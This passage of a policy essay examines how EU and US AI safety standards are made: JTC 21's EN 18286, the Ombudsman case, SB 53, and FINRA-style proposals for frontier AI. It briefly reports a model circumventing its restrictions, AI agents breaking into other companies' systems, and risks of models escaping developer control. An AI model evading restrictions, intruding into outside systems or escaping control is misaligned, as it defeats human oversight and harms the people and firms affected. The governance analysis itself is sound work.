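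This makes Europe a useful test of lock-in. If early standards are too hard to replace, we would expect the EU to have settled for ISO/IEC 42001 or something very close to it. Instead, it got a new standard almost three years after the international one, and that standard covers only one part of what the AI Act requires.

### What the Commission asked for

In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The work went to JTC 21, the joint committee the two bodies set up in 2021. In June 2025, the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act and dealt with high-risk systems.

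JTC 21 built on existing international standards. According to December 2023 figures cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, 35 per cent of all CEN standards were direct adoptions of ISO texts, and 81 per cent of CENELEC's were adoptions of IEC texts. In autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. The Observatory could identify editors for seven of those ISO/IEC texts, and six of the seven represented companies.

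Reusing the ISO/IEC texts has advantages. A company that sells in Europe and Japan has one set of terms to learn instead of two, and a committee short of time can spend it on harder subjects. But a company can gain the presumption of conformity only by meeting requirements, and many of the texts consist mostly of recommendations. JTC 21 would have had to strengthen those texts even if everyone had agreed with their content.

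### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The Commission's research centre warned in 2023 that important parts of the international work did not match the planned law. In May 2024 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the Act, pointed to gaps between ISO/IEC 42001 and the finished law, as adamleonsmith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ISO and IEC had published the standard only five months earlier.

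In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, why it had ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement on quality management. It had found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purpose of their management systems.

A hypothetical company that sells software for screening job applicants shows why the definition of risk matters. The software has wrongly rejected 1,000 older applicants, and fixing it would cost €100,000. The company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that anyone will find out, in which case it would lose €2 million. Its expected loss is €20,000, which is less than the cost of the fix, so if it considers only the risk to itself, it does not fix the software. The harm to the applicants is the same whether or not anyone finds out, and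 the Act is concerned with that harm.

The separate assessment of effects on people in ISO/IEC 42001 would at least make this company consider the applicants' interests, but the company would still decide how much weight to give them.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, gave the Observatory another reason. ISO/IEC 42001 is about an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act is about products. A regulator needs to know whether a particular system may go on sale, and a certificate for the organisation doesn't establish that.

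JTC 21 therefore drafted its own quality-management standard, prEN 18286. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to the national bodies for enquiry that October. It differs from ISO/IEC 42001 on several requirements.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft prEN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The organisation meets its own AI policy and the outside demands it decides to address | The provider complies with everything the Act requires of it |
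| Risk | The organisation sets its own limits, and assesses effects on people separately | Explicit requirements to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| After release | Measures for dealing with incidents are among the controls a company may leave out if it gives reasons | Separate clauses on monitoring products after sale and on reporting serious incidents |

The draft also has separate clauses for two kinds of risk that are easy to confuse: the risk that the management system will not work properly, and risks from the product. A company can't satisfy the second clause by showing that its paperwork is in good order.

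The draft is weaker on consulting the people affected. It describes how a provider can consult interested parties about fundamental rights, but this advice is in an "informative" annex, so it is not binding.

JTC 21 still connected its standard to the international work. Another annex shows which clauses correspond to ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) explains how companies that already use the international standard can build on it. The "EN" in BSI's name for that standard, "BS EN ISO/IEC 42001", means that Europe has also adopted it as an ordinary European standard, but complying with it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

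It is less clear whether the new text makes products safer. Brightwell, the hypothetical company from the previous section, let its medical chatbot give one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the chatbot counted as high-risk, the European standard would require Brightwell to address patients' safety directly, keep monitoring the chatbot after release and report serious incidents. But the standard is still a management-system standard, so it doesn't settle whether one in 1,000 is too many. The Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", and JTC 21 has not finished its separate standard on risk management.

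### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. The Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added people whom others described as members and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people, while the Commission said more than 200 were involved.

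| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, which mostly had one person each. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms, which were more likely to send several. Microsoft and IBM had four each.

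The Observatory saw no reason to suspect that some kinds of members were more likely than others to report their role. I'm less sure, because consultants can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants gain little from it. However, several people involved in the work told the Observatory that its list looked accurate.

The Commission, however, pointed the Ombudsman to a survey that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But it had earlier told the Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

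Much of the disagreement may be about how to classify consultants. The Observatory counts them with companies, which puts the company share at 55 per cent. If they were counted separately, its figures would put companies at 38 per cent and everyone else, including consultants, at 62. The survey may have counted many consultants as independent, but the Commission did not explain in its reply who counted as independent or how many people answered. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, so neither method can establish how many of them represent companies.

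A head count also doesn't measure much of a company's influence. National delegations vote on the drafts, and Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of them. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, had edited ISO/IEC 42001 for the international committee and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. Microsoft co-hosted a full meeting of JTC 21 at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. Meanwhile, an expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

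Heads of delegation have to present the position that their national committee agreed, so they can't just vote in their employer's interest. But one JTC 21 expert said they can still influence the result by how they speak: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

Other groups have some influence too. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with contributing to the new quality standard from the beginning. The EU helps fund this participation through operating grants, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the ETUC and must cover all their standards work, not just AI. Civil society members told the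 Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups, where they could argue but not vote.

Companies and consultants may well have been a majority on the committee, and the largest American companies wanted ISO/IEC 42001, but they did not get it. The most likely reason is that the Commission would not have accepted it. Seven Commission officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers. They had no vote and no part in the drafting, but they could warn members which texts the Commission would later refuse.

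### The Ombudsman's case

In July 2025 the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was not making the process open or balanced enough. It wanted the public to know who each expert worked for, which clients the consultants represented and what the minutes recorded. It pointed out that the Commission already had similar transparency rules for its own expert groups.

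The Commission replied that it couldn't publish information it did not have. It said the only affiliation the committee's online platform shows for an expert is the national body that appointed them. It also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The Commission's last argument was that its expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose people it needs. This is a good argument against copying the rule but a poor one against publishing affiliations, because a committee can disclose that some of its engineers work for Microsoft without removing them.

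CEN and CENELEC answered separately that their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, but that anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national member. They added that they had told the public more about the AI standards than they usually did about others. Their examples included a committee website and a newsletter on inclusiveness that the ETUC coordinated and that had about 500 subscribers.

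Two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice formed the background to the case. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor how they are made. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to the finished texts. But the Ombudsman wrote in a letter to the Commission's president that the court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)).

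Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their texts. She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more openness and made several non-binding suggestions.

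So an outsider who finds that a test has disappeared between two drafts still has no reliable way to learn who wanted it removed. Investigators had a similar problem with the infant sleeper, because ASTM had no written explanation of the 30-degree limit. The Commission's review can catch a standard that fails to meet the law. It is less likely to catch one that meets the law but could easily have required more, because the Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content.

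### Missed deadlines and a later law

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards, and also missed the August deadline that the Commission then set.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
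| October 2025 | National bodies receive prEN 18286 for enquiry |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes changes to the Act |
| July 2026 | The EU publishes the changes, and CEN-CENELEC announces EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 |

EN 18286 is the first published standard in support of the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal effect when the Commission decided to cite it, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October 2026. A company that follows the standard is now presumed to meet the Act's requirements on quality management. The other requested standards were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview that its research service keeps up to date.

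The EU responded to the delay by postponing parts of the law. It moved the start date of the rules for high-risk uses, such as education and employment, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, it moved the date by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives as reasons that the standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the authorities and procedures they need to enforce the Act.

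People will have less protection during the 16-month delay than under the original timetable, although the same law says that the changes will not reduce the level of protection. For example, a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection they would have had under the original timetable. The law's claim may still be true of what the Act will eventually require.

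Critics who think the Act is too strict are also dissatisfied with the changes. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU mainly gave itself more time.

Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately delaying JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. The companies did have a motive. But the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 held up the quality-management standard, and that standard was still the first to finish. The dispute therefore can't be the main reason the others are even later.

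The difficulty of the work is probably a better explanation. Nobody had written harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights before. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. Even without any lobbying, one would expect these problems when a committee tries to turn "acceptable risk" into something an engineer can test.

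Whatever the cause, the postponement sets a worrying precedent. If legislators delay a law whenever its standards are late, anyone who can slow the standards committee can delay the law. A company that prefers no rule to a strict one then gains from every extra round of comments, even if the committee eventually rejects its position.

### The power the Commission has not used

If a standards committee is slow or weak, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of conformity as the committee's standards would. Yeung and Shaw, who want public bodies to decide contested questions, would like the Commission to do this more often.

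In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

There are sensible reasons for this caution. A few dozen officials can't match the experience of several hundred engineers, and companies are more likely to understand a text they helped write. The Commission would also have had to start from the same unfinished drafts.

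But its restraint weakens the threat that might make a reluctant company compromise. In the earlier example of five companies arguing over weeks of testing, the least willing one gave way only if it expected something stricter from the government, whereas here it could expect a delay. The Commission can still refuse to cite a poor standard, but each refusal takes time, and everyone on the committee knows that the Commission has a deadline. As December 2027 approaches, the Commission may find it harder to reject a mediocre text.

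In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the European standard-setting system as a whole, to make it faster and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The changes may help with future laws, but JTC 21 has to finish most of its work under the present rules.

### Why replacement was possible

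Europe replaced the text that large companies preferred, which counts against the strongest version of the lock-in argument, though several things made this easier than it might be elsewhere.

Officials could judge ISO/IEC 42001 against requirements already in the Act. Without those requirements, the argument over the definition of risk would have been only a difference of opinion.

The Commission also controlled which standards were cited in the Official Journal. Anyone can publish a rival to ISO/IEC 42001, but only a cited standard gives companies the legal certainty they want. In Arthur's model, nobody adopts the better standard because nobody else has adopted it yet. Legal certainty overcomes this problem by giving companies a reason to adopt a standard before others do.

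Timing also helped, because ISO/IEC 42001 was less than a year old when the committee was arguing about it, and few companies had invested much in it. A company that obtained a three-year certificate in 2024 will have to renew it by the end of 2027 anyway, around when the rules for high-risk uses begin to apply. The annex that links the two standards lowers the cost further. The same decision would have been much more expensive if ISO/IEC 42001 had been in use for twenty years, with tens of thousands of certificates.

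The European replacement for ISO/IEC 42001 was cited 34 months after the original was published. That isn't unusually slow for a formal standard, since ISO allows a project 36 months before it lapses. But it is slow for AI, where MCP went through five versions in less time.

The new standard may reach beyond the EU. The members of CEN and CENELEC come from 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, and must adopt European standards as national ones without changes. But the standard will be voluntary in countries that don't apply the AI Act, and companies there can keep using only ISO/IEC 42001, which is less strict.

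### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

None of these standards deals directly with frontier models. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT that other companies can build into many products. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It relies instead on a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply. According to the Parliament's overview, the code can't give a presumption of conformity, unlike a harmonised standard.

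The independent chairs who drafted the code included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. But the Observatory found that model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, without the other participants.

That is good evidence of unequal access, but it doesn't establish what the companies changed, because the Observatory wrote while the chairs were still drafting.

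The chairs published a first draft in November 2024 and the final text eight months later, in July 2025. This was much faster than JTC 21 has managed, partly because no national bodies had to vote. A legal deadline also helped. The developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025 whether or not a code existed, although the Commission couldn't fine them for another year.

Most of the leading Western developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

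A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's requirements and find another way to show that it does. This is an important advantage over a purely private standard, which a company can escape by not taking part.

The code's content is more like a management standard than a test with a pass mark. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of the code's commitments, which covers who inside a company must manage the most serious risks. The company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is effective. It must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the arrangement in its safety framework.

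This commitment is more specific than telling a company to make somebody responsible. A developer whose safety team had no computing power for tests would struggle to claim it was following it. But more than a year after the code appeared, the Commission still needed a report to work out how companies should interpret the commitment and what they should do first.

The code also lets each signatory define the level of risk it will accept. Unlike Brightwell, which could choose its limit in private, a signatory has to justify its choice to a regulator, the AI Office. This should discourage the most careless choices, but two developers with equally dangerous models could still reach different decisions about releasing them.

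An expert from a non-profit told the Observatory that the code would arrive before any harmonised standard "and set the tone" for general-purpose models. If the Commission eventually asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on these models, the committee will probably start from the code, and companies that have organised their work around it will want to keep it. The independent chairs would then have the advantage of writing first, which companies usually have. Developers could also cite an established text if anyone proposed taking the decision about acceptable risk away from them.

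## Whether company standards prepare for law or keep it away: the United States

The European Commission could reject ISO/IEC 42001 because the AI Act gave it criteria for judging the standard. The United States has no comparable federal law for frontier models. Its rules mostly began as companies' own policies, and California and other states have since written parts of those policies into law.

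Basing law on company standards might be a good way to make it, since companies find out what is practical before legislators make it compulsory. It might also forestall a stricter law. Some federal bills that companies have backed or drafted would also override state laws (pre-emption). There were signs of all three in 2026.

### From company policy to California law

A safety framework is a developer's policy for deciding when a model is dangerous and what to do about it. It usually names a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, sets a capability threshold for each, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses that threshold. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

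At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks by early 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in 2023, then published papers on what a framework should contain, drawing largely on its members' practice.

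California's SB 53 made much of this mandatory for the largest developers from January 2026. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls it the "watered-down successor" of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and traces SB 53 to a report on frontier AI that he commissioned.

| Subject | Seoul commitments (2024) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Companies promise to publish one | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
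| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company still sets its own, and must describe them |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if risks stay above the threshold | No such duty, unless the company's framework includes one |
| Outside assessment | Companies consider it "as appropriate" | Companies must describe how they use it, but need no audit |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty to report | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
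| Whistleblowers | Nothing specific | Legal protection for employees who report catastrophic risks |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A developer must also explain how its framework takes account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The Forum's papers are an obvious source of those practices, so a text that companies wrote for themselves can now affect how a regulator reads a framework.

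The most important thing SB 53 left out is the promise to stop if a model is too dangerous. The law makes it harder for a developer to break its safety framework quietly, but it lets the developer weaken the framework. Suppose a framework rules out releasing any model that helps a novice with more than 20 per cent of the steps in making a pathogen, and the developer's new model helps with 30 per cent. Releasing the model would break the framework and therefore the law. But the developer can raise its limit to 40 per cent, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and release the model legally.

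Most leading American developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 passed, so the requirement to publish one was new only for those that didn't. But the law's reporting duty, whistleblower protections and penalties raised the minimum standard for every developer it covers.

Other states then built on it. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois went further by requiring independent auditors to verify key disclosures. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also warns states against "policy creep" beyond a short list of core elements: published frameworks, incident reports and audits. That list would keep the best parts of the state laws, but under it a state that required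 a pass mark would be going too far.

### When companies loosen their own rules

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models, which had been the best-known promise of its kind. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company's explanation that there was little sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

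This is the problem from the earlier game of two developers. If Anthropic paused alone, the other developers would keep going, and companies that cared less about safety might release equally dangerous models. The argument is reasonable, but every developer can use it, and a promise that lapses when competitors race ahead gives no protection when it is needed most.

OpenAI had already written a similar exception into its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Thomas adds that OpenAI cut its pre-release testing time in response to competition.

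Companies have tightened some rules too. OpenAI paused internal use of one model in 2026 after the model found ways around its restrictions, and later required an alignment evaluation before any wide internal use of its Astra model. These steps followed incidents inside the company, where OpenAI could have been harmed. The rules that companies loosened mostly concerned sacrifices a company would make to protect other people while its competitors made none.

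The companies' experience is decent evidence that voluntary frameworks need something to bind all the leading developers at once. In 2026, several of the companies proposed an institution to do that, borrowing the idea from stockbroking.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

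Federal law requires brokerages that trade securities for the public to join FINRA. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, which comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's.

A small rule change can take effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. For a larger change, the SEC first invites public comment and decides whether to approve it, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself. FINRA examines its members, investigates suspected violations, and can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

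The board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member, and 10 governors from the industry. If the industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to win 12 to 10.

### FINRA's record

The system has had serious failures. In 1994, economists noticed that dealers in the Nasdaq stock market, which FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police, hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. If competition would have cut the gap to an eighth, an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid $125 too much. The SEC responded by requiring more public members on the predecessor's board.

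FINRA also failed to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud from inside a member firm. It created a whistleblower office afterwards.

More recent complaints are that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, thought the fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them periodically than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigators, identified at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label.

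This looks a lot like the model by DeMarzo and his colleagues, in which a self-regulator does just enough to keep the government from stepping in, but it doesn't show that investors would have been better off without FINRA. The SEC has compared the system with alternatives several times and always kept it, because it values the industry's expertise and the lower cost. Still, the failures happened under a federal supervisor with far more power than anyone yet has over AI developers.

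### The plans for an AI version

In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed building on the state laws. The government's main institution for frontier safety would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. Google instead proposed a body modelled on FINRA, called a FARO. The FARO would cover foreign models used in the United States, and in the long run each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

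Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a personal version in July. Developers would initially submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, the government could make them a condition of distributing any model in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body to do the testing, working with government laboratories where national security was at stake.

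Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator under the SEC, and the White House drafted an executive order. According to 李's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

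The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | SEC approves and can change the rules | Federal supervision | None |
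| Funding | Industry fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
| Tests and auditors | Its own staff examine members | Tests models itself, with government laboratories for some risks | Supports outside tests and certifies auditors; may also run tests |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, no US distribution without testing | Not set out |
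| Who is outside | Nobody in the brokerage business | Nobody in the US market, once testing is mandatory | At first, Meta and many developers of open models |

The Standards Authority would also write rules for reporting incidents and spell out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises. Spelling this out could be useful because the text that sixteen companies signed in Seoul left each of them to decide what counted as an intolerable risk.

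The founders have considered several people to run it, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Their possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. They had not approached everyone on the list. Respected people would help, but whether the founding companies could dismiss them matters more.

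Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. This counts against the simplest account of forestalling, in which companies set up a private body to keep the government away. Meta and Nvidia did more to keep the government away, and neither is among the body's founders.

### The case for a supervised body

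Thomas, who studied at Harvard Law School, proposed a FINRA for AI in the online magazine Lawfare in April. Thomas argues that mandatory membership would solve the problem Anthropic complained about. A developer could spend three months on testing without losing customers to rivals, because they would have to do the same. Companies would supply knowledge the government lacks, and the body could update a test in weeks instead of waiting for Congress.

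*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a follow-up, addresses the worry that company-written rules will stay weak. Without outside pressure, the rule-writing body's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. Thomas therefore wants the supervising agency to be able to request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and to impose its own if the response is inadequate. The European Commission can make the same threat with its common specifications, but has been reluctant to do so.

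Independent governors would outnumber those from the industry by two or three. The money would come from a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. Thomas also answers the objection that big companies would use the rules to keep out small ones, arguing that compliance would add little to the billions of dollars it already costs to train a frontier model.

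All of this is a reason to have a standards body backed by law. The planned Standards Authority could not make a rival join, and it has no supervisor who could demand a better rule. It resembles INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, but INPO could refer a bad plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while the AI authority would have no comparable regulator to turn to.

CAISI might grow into that role, but its leadership has been unstable this year. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Companies that regulate themselves have less to fear from the government when it struggles to keep someone in charge of its tests.

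### Capture, open models and the law

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued risky securities paid the agencies that rated them. A majority of independent governors may not be enough to prevent this conflict of interest, because their interests can drift towards the industry's over time.

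They would split the work three ways. Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" means, developers would fund the shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. They would also tie funding to access, so that a company couldn't withdraw its model after a bad result while continuing to pay its fees. Each company now decides whether to give access for each release.

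The cigarette and infant-sleeper cases support this proposal, because even an honest laboratory would not have helped much by applying the companies' standards.

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the founding group, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, raise a particular difficulty because a developer can't recall the copies if the model fails a later test, whereas it can withdraw a closed model. A standard that requires developers to monitor every user would rule out even harmless open models.

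Hassabis would give open-source developers a voice on the board. Thomas would have the government pay to test open models and keep a register of those that passed, and companies could deploy an open model only if it was on the register. Public funding seems fairer than making a small developer pay for tests designed around a closed product, but the government would have to decide how much testing to fund.

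If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly shut a competitor out of the market, they might face an antitrust lawsuit like Hydrolevel's. Publishing a test is much less risky for them than enforcing one. A statute could exempt their safety work from antitrust law, as the law does for FINRA. Thomas suggests that until Congress passes one, the president could use the Defense Production Act to approve a voluntary agreement.

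According to an analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Constitution bars Congress from giving a private body coercive power without government oversight. In an early ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court found that FINRA, the private body that oversees brokerage firms, probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If a private body barred a laboratory from releasing a model worth billions of dollars, the laboratory could raise the same objection.

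Government review would answer the objection, but it would slow the body down, and speed was one of the main reasons for having it. Cato points to finance as a precedent. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. By 1975, Congress had given the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and penalties, partly because self-regulation had left gaps.

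Cato would rather have several specialised bodies, for example one for cyber risks and one for biological risks, each under the agency that already knows the subject. Private experts would write the tests, and the government would make any decision to block a model. Cato acknowledges that developers might seek out the most lenient body, and proposes that CAISI set minimum standards for all of them.

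The constitutional objection barely applies to the Standards Authority as planned, because the Authority would have no government power to misuse. For the same reason, a developer that disliked the Authority's findings could probably ignore them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report, President Trump signed an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would check whether AI systems worked as their designers intended, and to keep their systems from hacking into others in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data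 centre expansion* (2026).

It was voluntary and had no deadlines. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

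These deadlines are short, and the accord covers Meta and Nvidia, which had opposed a new regulator. It also brings in outside auditors, which SB 53 did not require. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The word "internal" would also let each company set its own standards. One company could require an alert whenever an agent tries to leave its test environment, while another could record only successful escapes. Both would have minimum standards by the deadline. Auditors could tell the public whether each company had followed its own rules, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does, but they couldn't say which company was safer without a common test.

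The Standards Authority could write that test and certify the auditors. This would give the authority a use and add some technical content to the accord. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would then have written the test for all six signatories, including three that had no part in planning the authority.

### Who may block a release

The companies disagree most about what happens when a model fails. The government already intervenes, but without a settled procedure. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal talks. A developer might reasonably want a law that set out in advance when the government could impose such restrictions.

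Under Hassabis's plan, mandatory testing could eventually keep a model off the American market. OpenAI wants mandatory national requirements and wants the federal government to lead on testing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that shared standards should determine when development must slow or stop. Yet OpenAI's proposal for global standards, published twelve days later, ruled out licences and approval requirements, which makes it hard to see who would stop development.

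In October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which made the company's position clearer. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The developers they evaluated could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government would also have to convince a court.

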